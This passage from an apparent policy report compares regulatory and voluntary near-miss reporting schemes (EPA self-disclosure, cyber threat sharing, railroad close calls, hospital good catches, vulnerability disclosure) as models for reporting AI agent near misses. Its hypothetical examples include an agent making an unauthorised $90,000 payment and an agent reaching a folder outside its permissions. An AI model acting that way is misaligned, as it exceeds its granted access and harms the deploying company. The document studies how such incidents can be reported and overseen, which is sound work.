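Disclosure seems to have earned companies a second reward, which the policy itself does not promise. Stafford estimated how a disclosure in 2001 affected the chance of an inspection in 2002, with a statistical model that allowed for the possibility that facilities disclosed because they expected an inspection. On average, disclosing cut the chance by four-fifths. The estimates for typical facilities were even larger:

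| Compliance record, 1997–2001 | Chance of inspection without disclosure | Chance after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 1.87% | 0.04% |
| No detected violations | 1.57% | 0.12% |
| At least one detected violation | 15.33% | 0.08% |

These figures are less precise than they look because so few facilities disclosed. The model also assumes that a state's immunity law affects inspections only by changing who discloses. If states with such laws also inspected differently for other reasons, the estimates could be wrong.

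A drop this large would give a company with a bad record a strong reason to report a minor violation, such as a missing form. It could then pollute more freely during what Stafford calls an "enforcement holiday". A later theoretical paper (Stafford 2008) shows that lenient treatment of companies that report can either support ordinary compliance or replace it. So few facilities disclosed in 2001 that this tactic could not have done much damage nationally, but the risk would grow if more facilities disclosed.

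Whether inspectors were right to relax depends on how the companies behaved afterwards. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. On average, those that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but there was no evidence of either among facilities with a history of problems. The abstract of the published version, Toffel and Short (2011), reports more broadly that companies improved their compliance and environmental performance after reporting themselves.

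Stafford found the largest drop in inspections among facilities with poor records, which conflicts with Toffel and Short's draft. The studies cover different laws, and hazardous-waste inspectors may have been more forgiving than air inspectors. The draft's result would mean that inspectors were good at telling serious companies from the rest, while Stafford's would mean that some of the worst facilities got the biggest reward. Even the favourable result does not prove that disclosing made any company cleaner, because companies that were already improving their management might have been more willing to report.

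### Near misses that break no law

An environmental violation breaks a known rule and carries a penalty that lawyers can estimate, so the EPA can persuade a company to report by waiving part of that penalty. Most agent near misses, like the blocked payment, break no law. The penalty s in Kaplow and Shavell's rule is then zero, so a company will report only if reporting has no downside or brings some other benefit.

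Lower penalties for self-reporting could work for the minority of near misses that involve a violation. For example, a company may break privacy law if its agent opens medical records without permission, even if nobody misuses them. A legal duty to report near misses would create many more such cases, because failing to report one would be an offence. But a regulator would still need a way to discover unreported near misses, and the hazardous-waste figures suggest that lower penalties do little when inspections are rare.

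Pfaff and Sanchirico's extra penalty for ignorance may be easier to adapt, because a regulator can apply it after an accident. Suppose the freight company's agent pays a stranger, causing a loss large enough to bring a penalty. Investigators could check whether earlier logs contained blocked payments of the same kind. The company would pay more if it had never looked at those logs than if it had looked and fixed what it found. This would give it a reason to search for near misses before an accident, but no particular reason to tell anyone else about them.

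## Cyber threat sharing and railroad close calls: whether companies join protected schemes

A fine that the government can waive gives airlines and factories a reason to report, but most agent near misses carry no fine. Two US schemes collect warnings whether or not anyone has broken a rule. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that pass on information about hacking, and the Confidential Close Call Reporting System protects railroad workers who report unsafe events. Joining is voluntary for companies, so membership shows whether protection is enough to make them join. By 2024 the government's automated channel for cyber threats had 87 non-federal participants, and in March 2026 only one large freight railroad took part in the close-call system.

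### What the 2015 Act protects

When a company shares information under the Act, it gets four main protections, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists:

- Nobody can successfully sue the company for sharing or receiving the information. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss such a case.
- Competitors can exchange the information without breaking antitrust law, though they still may not fix prices or divide up a market.
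- Government bodies do not have to release the information under public-records laws.
- Regulators face limits on how they use it.

The Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information, but not from lawsuits over the incident itself. If hackers steal customers' data, the customers can presumably still sue the company over the theft. The Act therefore removes only part of R, which in the first section's rule is the loss a company expects after reporting.

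A company can share two kinds of information: cyber threat indicators, which are the details needed to describe or identify a threat or weakness, and defensive measures, which detect or block one. Before sharing, the company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. If it doesn't, it loses the Act's protection, though it has not necessarily broken the law.

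Some of the official examples are near misses. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) describes a manufacturer that finds malicious software on its network before it has run. In another example, a company's logs show someone testing whether its website still has a recently discovered flaw. Neither company has to show that it suffered any harm.

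The Act might already cover some agent near misses. It defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help somebody defeat a security control. If a bookkeeping agent found a way into a folder that its permissions exclude, the freight company could probably share that weakness. It probably could not share details of the blocked $90,000 payment, because that agent didn't defeat a security control. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, from the Congressional Research Service, notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI, so a company's lawyers would have to judge such cases themselves.

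### Who joined the automated channel

In 2016 CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, opened a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing. A participant signs an agreement and connects a server to its security equipment, which then sends and receives indicators without anyone writing a report. CISA removes the supplier's name from each indicator unless the supplier agrees to be identified.

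The figures below come from a 2025 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. Non-federal participants include companies, state and local governments, foreign partners and industry groups.

| Year | Non-federal participants | Federal participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
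|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 74 | 30 | No figure given |
| 2017 | 155 | 33 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 219 | 33 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 223 | 45 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 252 | 52 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 129 | 21 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 18 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 71 | 17 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 87 | 18 | 10.3 million |

Between 2020 and 2024, the number of non-federal participants fell by about two-thirds. The Act was in force throughout, so something other than a loss of legal protection must have caused the decline. The Record reported that the inspector general, in an earlier audit, had partly blamed CISA's lack of a strategy to recruit and keep members. CISA began work on one in September 2024.

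The quality of the information may also have mattered. A review of 2019 and 2020, when membership was at its highest, found that the information participants received was not always good enough to identify and stop threats, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* (2024). In the latest audit, the participants who gave their views called the service useful. But only ten of the 135 participants the auditors approached responded, and those ten probably did not include companies that had given up on the service.

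The number of indicators shared depends mostly on one or two large contributors. Sharing collapsed in 2022 because a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agency had unspecified security concerns about transferring its data. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one private cybersecurity platform, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million instead of 10.3 million. The platform added roughly 4.4 million indicators to each collection, so the total probably counts many of them twice.

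These figures do not cover everything companies share under the Act. An industry group can take part as one member and pass warnings to hundreds of companies. Companies can also send information by email or give it directly to each other without losing the legal protection. Membership of the automated channel may therefore have fallen only because companies found better ways to share. Even so, in eight years of legal protection and free service, the channel never had more than 252 non-federal participants.

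### What happened when the protection lapsed

The Act expired on schedule after 30 September 2025. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the protections were absent from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. The lapses could serve as a natural experiment because they removed the protections while CISA had no immediate plans to close the automated channel.

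Tony Monell, a former Defense Department adviser, predicted that without the Act information sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight", according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Congressional Research Service warned that the market for cybersecurity services between companies might also collapse.

The best available account of what followed is much less alarming. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence about hacking, said in October 2026 that there had not been "too much change" in sharing (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The remark is more credible because Daniel wants Congress to renew the Act and would have had reason to report a collapse. But Daniel said the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or existing ones from sharing more.

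Both observations could be true. A company that already shares has paid for the equipment, trained its staff and had its lawyers approve the arrangement, so it may keep sharing through a six-week lapse in protection. A company that has not started would have to spend that money without knowing whether the protection will exist next year. If so, the damage from a lapse would emerge slowly, because some companies would never join, and it would not show up in a count of current sharing.

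Nobody seems to have published figures for sharing during either lapse. Even a monthly count from the automated channel would be hard to interpret, because one platform supplied over 80% of the indicators and its decisions would largely determine the total. The first lapse also overlapped with a partial government shutdown, and CISA was issuing fewer alerts because it had less money and fewer staff. Information that companies had shared before the expiry date kept its protection. A Senate bill would have covered the gap retroactively, so companies may have risked sharing in the hope that Congress would eventually protect them.

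Congress has since extended the Act for only months at a time. A September funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 1 November, 35 business groups asked for a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill, but only the House version of the bill contained one (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, would not accept a long renewal without a provision stopping officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. As of late November, the expiry date had not changed.

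The business groups, which were lobbying for the Act's renewal, wrote that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. Daniel's account suggests that companies already sharing depend on that certainty less than the groups claimed. Companies may need more reassurance before they share information about AI, which Congress did not have in mind when it passed the Act in 2015. Experts consulted for GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and Bureaucracy Times reports that they saw uncertainty over liability as a main reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools.

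### How railroads collect close calls

The railroad close-call system requires more of a company than the 2015 Act does, because the company has to give up some of its power over staff. A close call is an unsafe event or condition that could have had more serious consequences, such as a train passing a stop signal without hitting anything. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, began testing the system in 2007 and made it permanent in 2014.

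A railroad joins by signing an agreement with the FRA and the unions that sets out which workers and locations the system covers. Workers then report close calls to NASA, which removes identifying details much as it does for pilots. The reports go to a peer review team of union members, managers and an FRA inspector. The team looks for causes and proposes corrective actions, and workers hear what came of their reports.

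In return, the railroad agrees not to discipline workers over the close calls they report under the agreement. The rail union SMART describes the principle behind this as a belief that railroaders do not make mistakes intentionally. The promise protects workers from their employer but does little to protect the railroad itself, which has to let a regulator's inspector help examine its mistakes.

### What the pilot sites achieved

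The FRA tested the system at four sites, run by Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019) followed the sites as part of a 12-year evaluation, described in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*. They combined the reports and corrective actions with interviews, the railroads' accident records and surveys of workers' attitudes at the start and end.

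Derailments fell at three of the four sites, disciplinary hearings at two, and injuries at one. Attitudes to safety improved at all four. At one site, derailments caused by human error fell by 41%. At another, derailments were 30% lower and injuries 18% lower when workers used the system heavily.

These are large improvements, but the evaluation cannot show that the system caused all of them. Railroads and unions chose to take part, and those willing to try such a cooperative system may already have been getting safer. The comparison with periods of heavy use has a similar weakness, since a good local manager might both encourage reports and prevent derailments. The FRA also paid for the evaluation, and one of the researchers worked there. Still, derailments are harder to misreport than attitudes, and a fall at three of four sites is better evidence than most reporting schemes have.

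A railroad also keeps much of the benefit of fixing its own close calls, because derailments are expensive. This should have made it easier to persuade railroads to join a reporting system than to persuade companies to share cyber threat information, where most of the benefit goes to other companies.

### The freight railroads' pledge

In March 2023 every Class I freight railroad, the class for the largest companies, promised to join. A month earlier, a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals had derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and the industry was under intense public pressure.

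Three years later, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* list, updated on 19 March 2026, had 22 entries. Most were passenger railroads, commuter railroads or small freight lines, and one was a national historic site. Norfolk Southern was the only Class I freight railroad, and it had joined only for a pilot.

Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, both large freight railroads, had each hosted one of the original test sites but were not on the list. Derailments fell at three of the four sites, so they must have fallen at the site of at least one of these two companies. Evidence that the system worked was apparently not enough to keep either company in it.

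Discipline was a major obstacle. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the large railroads wanted to keep the power to discipline some of the workers who reported, and that the unions opposed this. If a train driver passes a stop signal three times and reports it each time, a manager may reasonably want to take that driver off the job. But drivers who think repeated reports could end their careers may not report at all. Aviation's compromise is to let a pilot use the penalty waiver only once in five years.

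The pledge counts against relying on reputation as an incentive. It let the railroads look responsible while people were paying attention, before any of them had settled the terms. By the time anyone could check whether they had followed through, East Palestine was no longer in the news every day.

Joining a scheme does not guarantee that a company's workers will file useful reports, either. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a pilot for train drivers and conductors at three terminals. It does not name the railroad, though Norfolk Southern seems most likely. Many workers did not trust the promise of confidentiality and protection from discipline. The pilot was due to last 12 months, the same length as earlier safety initiatives that the railroad had started and then dropped, so workers had some reason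 to wonder whether they would still be protected after they reported.

The number of reports varied between terminals, and reports often lacked the detail the review teams needed. The railroad had introduced the system over two days at the places where crews start their shifts, so anyone absent or hired later missed the training. The evaluation covered only the first nine months, so trust may have improved afterwards.

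Participants in the pilot also struggled to spread what they learned. One review team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it at its own terminal. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other locations probably had the same problem, but it had not recommended a wider change. This difficulty within a single railroad suggests that competitors will need more than permission to share before they pass warnings to each other.

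### Why companies stay out

Companies that contribute to the cyber scheme get little in return. A company can receive the government's indicators without supplying any, and the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* forbids federal agencies to make their sharing, grants or contracts conditional on what a company contributes. These rules keep the scheme voluntary but rule out the most obvious reward for taking part. The ban applies only to federal bodies, so private sharing groups can set stricter terms.

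Low returns explain the railroads' reluctance less well, because railroads would benefit from their own repairs. They seem to have cared more about keeping control over their staff. That concern may be weaker for companies that deploy agents. The freight company would give up only the power to punish people, such as the engineer who gave its bookkeeping agent too much access or the clerk who approved a bad payment. It could still restrict the agent or shut it down.

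Companies in the cyber scheme have to wonder whether Congress will renew the law that protects them and whether their information meets its conditions. In the railroad scheme, workers doubted their own employer. A scheme for agent near misses could have both problems if it relied on employees to report to managers and on managers to report to outsiders.

Both schemes are free to join, but taking part takes effort. CISA officials told the inspector general's auditors that some federal agencies were reluctant to spend staff time preparing indicators for outsiders, and that software vendors did not consistently support the required format. Participants also struggled to pick out the indicators relevant to their industry. The small railroad pilot had a seven-member review team at each of the three terminals, which meant filling 21 places. People involved said the railroad could not sustain separate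 teams if it expanded the system.

The rule from the first section explains why better legal protection might not change this. If outsiders will almost certainly never discover a near miss, then even if a law reduced R to zero, the company would report only if the private benefit b exceeded the cost of preparing the report, c. The 2015 Act reduces R but gives contributors little b. The railroad system offers a larger b, fewer derailments, but it requires companies to give up staff time and authority, and most of the large freight railroads have so far declined to do so.

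## Hospitals: recognition for staff who report near misses

Many hospitals try to get more near-miss reports by calling near misses "good catches" and giving the staff who report them a certificate or small prize. Hospital near misses rarely carry a fine that anyone could waive, so these programmes resemble the case of the freight company's clerk more than the airline and factory schemes do. But almost all of them reward a nurse or doctor for telling the hospital, and there is much less evidence on whether the hospital then tells anyone else.

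### How a good-catch programme works

At one Pennsylvania hospital, a patient care assistant was moving a patient into a bed when the bed rolled, even though its wheels were locked. Nobody was hurt. The assistant mentioned it at the unit's daily safety meeting, and staff found that the wheel locks on 60% of the unit's beds needed repair. *Promote a Culture of Safety with Good Catch Reports* (Wallace, Mamrol and Finley, 2017) describes this incident and how several hospitals in the state reward such reports.

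Staff send nominations by email, phone, paper form or the hospital's reporting software. Some hospitals accept anonymous nominations, and half of the programmes exclude senior executives from winning. Each month the hospital picks winners by drawing names at random or having a committee score each catch. Winners get a thank-you note, which most of the hospitals also put in the employee's record, and sometimes a pin, gift card, meal voucher or paid time off. At UPMC Hamot, a top executive presents plaques to four employees each quarter in front of their colleagues. The manager who set up that programme says good-catch reports have risen by about 30%.

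Good catch awards often go to staff who caught somebody else's mistake, such as a wrong medication order or a mislabelled specimen. The clerk who stopped the $90,000 payment would be a natural winner, but an engineer who admitted giving the agent too much access would not. A company that reports a near miss is in both positions, because it is disclosing its own mistake as well as its catch.

### MD Anderson's baseball league

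The best-known programme began at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The hospital launched an anonymous system for reporting close calls in May 2003, but staff used it little. In December 2005 it turned reporting into a baseball-themed competition on five nursing units, and it added more units every six months. In *26,000 Close Call Reports*, Simmons, Mick and colleagues, who worked at the hospital, count 25,921 reports between December 2005 and July 2007, or about 1,300 a month.

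Each accepted report scored a point for the reporter's unit. Reports carried a code for the unit but not the reporter's name, so the hospital could reward a team without knowing who wrote each report. In each division, the team with the most reports won a pizza party and a mention in the nursing newsletter. Each team also had "most valuable players", who received certificates signed by executives.

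Reports of potential errors rose by 1,468% in the six-month pilot, according to Becker's ASC Review, but the starting level was low and the competition was only one of several changes. Two months before the pilot, the hospital had opened the system to all units and put a reporting icon on every computer desktop. Units that joined the league received training and a form that prompted nurses to record safety concerns at the end of each shift. They also got weekly updates on what the hospital was doing about their reports, and a visit from the head of nursing. Nobody tested the competition without the other changes, so its own effect is unknown.

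Reporting continued for at least 20 months, but it jumped whenever a new six-month season began or new units joined, so some of the enthusiasm probably faded in between.

The scoring also gave staff a reason to report trivial events, because every accepted report earned one point whatever its importance. An average month's total, divided among the 14 units taking part at one stage, would come to about three reports per unit per day. Many reports showed only that existing safeguards, such as routine checks of patients' charts, had worked. Others led to repairs. After nurses reported that they kept having to replace a leaking intravenous tube, the manufacturer found and fixed a bad weld, according to Relias Media's *Enlist staff to find system flaws before errors occur*. Simmons and colleagues sorted the reports by type and cause rather than by how much harm each event could have done, so it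 is impossible to calculate what share were trivial.

Some teams asked why the hospital rewarded units that reported many problems and ignored units that fixed problems without reporting them. Managers replied that an unreported fix helps only one patient, while a report lets the hospital correct the cause.

### Awards compared with feedback

Other hospitals have seen increases too. Wallace and colleagues write that good-catch reports rose by 240% in a children's unit at Penn State's Hershey Medical Center after it started a "Great Catch" programme. All the safety managers they interviewed said reports had gone up, but these managers worked at hospitals that already had a programme, and they may be inclined to speak well of their own.

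Hospitals have also increased reporting without giving awards. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes a pilot on two nursing units that gave nurses feedback on what happened to their reports. Reports rose from four a week to ten, and the share that concerned near misses rose from about 6% to 47%. Near-miss reports therefore went from about one a month to nearly five a week.

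*Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* followed trainee doctors for 30 months while their hospital added one measure after another:

| Measure added | Average reports per month |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| More education | 5.8 |
| Involvement of senior leaders | 8.8 |
| Feedback on reports | 12.3 |
| Money | 16.6 |

Each row includes the measures above it, and the differences between successive measures were not statistically significant. Still, the trainees were already filing about 20 times as many reports as before when they were first offered money. Learning that a report changed something may matter as much as a prize, and a deployer's managers could tell their clerks what their reports changed at little cost.

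*Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care* (Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues, 2022) found only four well-designed tests of any method of increasing incident reporting. Two showed a significant improvement and two did not, and the reviewers declined to draw conclusions for practice.

Johns Hopkins Hospital avoided rewarding staff for the number of reports they filed. At one of its surgical centres, a team investigates reports, fixes the hazard and gives a Good Catch award to whoever identified it. *Patient safety reporting systems* (2012) counts 29 hazards that earned an award from 2008 onwards, and the hospital sustained 25 of the resulting improvements. One of the hazards was vials of a blood thinner at a dangerously high concentration. This is good evidence that the awards went to serious reports, but it does not show that the awards prompted those reports.

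### How much staff leave out

A rise in reports doesn't show how many events still go unreported. To find out, researchers take a random sample of patients, have clinicians read their medical records for signs of harm, and then check whether the hospital's reporting system contains the same events.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined the reporting of harm to patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people. All 189 hospitals surveyed had reporting systems, but staff had reported only about 14% of the harm. Staff did not think they were supposed to report most of the missing events. Another 25% of all events were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. The 40 events they reported led to 28 investigations and five policy changes.

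Classen and colleagues found an even larger gap in 2011. They reviewed 795 patient records at three US hospitals using a method that looks for signs of harm, such as an order for an antidote. The method detected 354 harmful events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had caught four.

The inspector general repeated the study with patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had missed 49% of harm events and captured 35%, and the rest were unclear. The capture rate was much higher than in 2008, but the new study counted an event as captured if any of a hospital's systems had recorded it. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* explains that hospitals mostly caught these events by reviewing records or monitoring patients in real time. Staff may therefore be no more willing to report than they were in 2008.

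The Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient safety agency, attributes some underreporting to reluctance but says that staff far more often fail to recognise harm because it is so routine. Fear of punishment therefore seems to be a smaller problem than people might expect, and awards and immunity can do little to help staff recognise harm. The centre also says that hospitals that use software to search their records find about ten times as many serious harm events.

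These studies measure unreported harm, and unreported near misses are harder to count. If a nurse notices the wrong drug and puts it back on the shelf, the patient's record may not mention the mistake. Surveys can give a rough estimate. In *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, 1,551 of 2,200 operating-room nurses in China remembered seeing a near miss in the past year, and only 31% of those had formally reported one. An AI agent's log could allow a more accurate count, because it would normally include the wrong payment that the clerk stopped.

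### Why better-led units recorded more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied drug errors in eight hospital units and expected to find fewer where staff thought well of their managers. The recorded error rates were higher in those units. Edmondson's explanation was that a recorded rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them.

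Suppose one unit makes 100 errors and reports 10 of them, while another makes 60 and reports 30. The second unit is safer but has three times as many errors on record.

The units in the study differed greatly in how they treated mistakes. A nurse in a punitive unit described being "made to feel like a two-year-old", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. In the more open units, nurse managers discussed their own mistakes with staff. Eight units are too few to rule out other explanations, such as well-regarded managers running units with sicker patients. But the finding shows that error counts can mislead, as they do in aviation, even within a single hospital, where everyone has the same reporting system and legal protection.

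A high count of near misses does not prove that a hospital's staff report openly. Wallace and colleagues describe a hospital that reported three times as many good catches per serious event as similar hospitals did. Medication errors made up 98% of its good catches, and it reported fewer laboratory errors than its peers. One department had probably learned to report while others had not.

### The legal privilege for shared reports

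A hospital that writes down its mistakes creates evidence for patients who sue. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 therefore protects what hospitals share with patient safety organisations. A federal health research agency oversees these organisations. They collect reports from many hospitals and send back analysis and recommendations, but they cannot fine or close a hospital.

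Under the Act, a patient who sues generally cannot obtain a report that the hospital prepared for a patient safety organisation, or the accompanying analysis. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or documents that the hospital keeps for other purposes, so the patient can still prove what happened. The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing employees who report to such an organisation in good faith.

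Courts have disagreed about whether the privilege covers reports that a hospital had to write anyway. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court upheld the privilege when a state regulator demanded a pharmacy chain's internal reports of medication errors. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court held that the privilege did not cover an incident report that state rules required. The same court softened its position in 2016 and allowed hospitals that meet their state reporting duties to keep other material privileged. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of harmful incidents.

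The privilege is therefore safest for information that no other law requires a company to record. Most agent near misses, like the blocked payment, would qualify today. But if lawmakers required companies to keep records of near misses, courts might treat those records as the Kentucky court treated the incident report. Lawmakers who combined a reporting duty with a privilege would have to specify which documents each one covers.

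### From the hospital to outsiders

Hospitals often fail to report harm to the authorities even when they know about it and are required to. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined 94 harm events that hospitals had captured in their own systems. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these events, but they reported five. They reported only one of the eight events that they had to report to state authorities, and two of the seven they left out contributed to patients' deaths. In some cases hospitals had misunderstood the rules.

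The hospitals reported seven (9%) of the 79 events that they had no duty to report. This low rate leaves out anything they told patient safety organisations, because the 2005 Act keeps that information confidential. The Act may encourage hospitals to share information, but its confidentiality rules make it hard to tell whether they do.

The organisations' own figures suggest that many hospitals share a great deal. Press Ganey, a healthcare company that runs one of them, says 194 health systems reported 870,733 safety events to it for its 2026 report. Hospitals get analysis in return, which raises b in the rule from the first section, and they face little legal risk, which lowers R. But the total doesn't show what share of their events hospitals report, or how many they would have reported without the privilege.

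Pennsylvania hospitals must by law report near misses as well as harm to a state body, the Patient Safety Authority. In its *Annual Report*, the Authority describes Pennsylvania as the only state that requires reports of safety events however minor. *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026) counts 326,672 reports in 2025, of which 96% concerned "incidents" rather than serious events. Not all of these incidents were near misses in the strict sense, since the category seems to include errors that reached a patient without causing harm. Even so, no voluntary arrangement among AI deployers comes close to this volume.

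Practices that encourage staff to report events may not encourage hospitals to do the same. *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting* found that, in Japan, the practices associated with more reports from staff differed from those associated with hospitals' reports to a national body. The national body accepts only reports of deaths, which carry a high risk of lawsuits, while staff mostly report minor events. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of who reports from that of how serious the event was.

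A campaign in Arkansas comes closest to testing recognition at both levels. In 2017 a patient safety organisation encouraged 45 hospitals to start good-catch programmes, and near-miss reports rose by 47%, according to American Data Network's *Good Catch Initiative* (2019). The company runs the organisation and published the result as marketing. The increase was 246 reports a month, or between five and six per hospital, and the hospitals also received help with training, forms and safety committees. They had already joined a protected scheme, so the campaign shows at most that recognition can increase reporting through a channel that a company has agreed to use. The award that American Data Network describes went to a doctor, not to a hospital.

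## Software vulnerabilities: public credit, legal protection and the burden of checking

Hospitals give awards to their own staff, while in computer security, organisations thank outsiders who find flaws in their software. Many also promise not to take legal action against these outsiders, and some pay them. Some recipients can no longer keep up with the number of reports, especially since AI tools made flaws easy to find.

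An outsider who reports a software flaw loses nothing when it becomes public and may gain a reputation, whereas a company that disclosed its own agent's near miss would be reporting on itself. The closer parallel is a software vendor that publishes a flaw in its own service after fixing it, even though customers don't need to do anything and might never have known. Microsoft and Google both promised in 2024 to do this for critical flaws in their cloud services.

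### From a discovered flaw to a public record

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. An organisation with a vulnerability disclosure programme publishes an address for reports, lists the systems that people may test and says how it will treat those who report. A recent disclosure involved curl, a free program for transferring data that Apple and Microsoft include in their operating systems. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, announced a coming fix for a flaw in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) and explained the flaw after the release.

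1. Luna Tong, at Anthropic, found that a malicious server could make curl reuse memory it had already given up, and possibly run the attacker's code.
2. Tong reported the flaw to curl's team with a demonstration that the team could run.
3. The team checked the claim and rated how serious it was, a step known as triage. It chose "high" over "critical" because an attack would need several unlikely conditions.
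4. Developers wrote a fix and moved the next release forward by a few weeks. They withheld the details until then, but planned to warn Linux distributors and paying customers early.
5. The flaw got a number, CVE-2026-92392, in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that security tools use to recognise known flaws. The fix and the details came out on 14 October.
6. Stenberg named Tong as the finder.

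A bug bounty follows the same steps but also pays the reporter, usually more for a worse flaw. An unpaid programme offers credit and the prospect that somebody will fix the problem.

In July 2026, security agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published voluntary joint advice, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). According to TechInformed, one reason for the advice is that companies may overlook reports sent to ordinary customer support. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on disclosure policy, lists the main recommendations, which are that vendors acknowledge a report within two or three business days, promise legal protection, drop secrecy agreements that would stop a researcher from ever speaking, and assign CVE identifiers to flaws they find internally.

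### What finders want

The best-known survey of why people report software flaws dates from 2016, when a working group convened by NTIA, part of the US Commerce Department, collected answers from 414 security researchers and 285 vendors. More than nine in ten researchers said they generally told the vendor about a flaw and coordinated publication. Only 15% expected any reward, but 70% expected the vendor to communicate with them, according to CyberScoop's *Hackers expect replies, not rewards, for finding bugs*. Researchers who went public without the vendor usually did so because they were frustrated by poor communication. Hospital staff seem to respond to feedback in much the same way.

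FedScoop reported that just over half of the researchers worked independently. People who answer a government survey about responsible disclosure are probably more cooperative than average, and someone who does not expect money may still want it. The figures also do not show how much being credited by name matters. Independent researchers have a clear reason to want credit, since they can show a list of CVEs to a future employer, but a freight company has no comparable use for a list of its own agent's mistakes.

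curl offers a rough comparison of paid and unpaid reporting, because it closed its bounty on 1 February 2026. Reports did not dry up. By April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*. So people will report flaws in a famous program without payment. Whether payment had been lowering the quality of reports is harder to say. AI tools improved over the same months, curl changed its reporting platform and then changed back, and developers from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend.

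In the 2016 survey, 80% of mature companies with a process for handling vulnerabilities said they had set it up because customers care about security, according to Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation*. This is some evidence that reputation influences companies as well as individuals. But handling other people's reports commits a company to much less than publishing its own mistakes, and the companies that already had a process were presumably those that cared most.

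### Legal protection for the finder

Testing someone else's computer system can break anti-hacking laws, even if the tester means well. In the 2016 survey, 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a vendor. NTIA's report nonetheless concluded that this fear was "not a barrier per se", though it might change how people disclose. A researcher who fears legal action could, for example, post a flaw anonymously instead of contacting the vendor. Legal protection might therefore lead more researchers to report flaws to vendors without greatly increasing the number who disclose them at all.

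The US government tried legal protection for security research on a large scale. Before 2020, fewer than ten civilian federal agencies had a disclosure programme, according to PubKGroup. In September of that year, CISA (2020) ordered civilian executive-branch agencies to publish a disclosure policy for their internet-accessible systems. They had 180 days to comply, Infosecurity Magazine reported, and had to promise not to "recommend or pursue legal action" over research they judged a good-faith effort to follow the policy. CISA supplied a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* for agencies to adapt.

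CISA also opened a shared platform for reports in 2021. The figures below come from SC Magazine for the first period and The Record for the second.

| Period | Reports submitted | Valid | Share valid | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in 2021 to end of 2022 | 4,091 | 1,330 | 32.5% | 1,119 |
| 2023 | 7,058 | 1,094 | 15.5% | 872 |

Up to the end of 2022, agencies took an average of 38 days to fix or address a reported flaw. The platform brought in useful information, but the legal promise's contribution is unknown because the order also gave people an address to write to, and there is no earlier count of reports for comparison. The share of valid reports halved as the number of reports grew. Part of that fall may come from a difference in counting, since the earlier total covers unique submissions and the later one may include duplicates.

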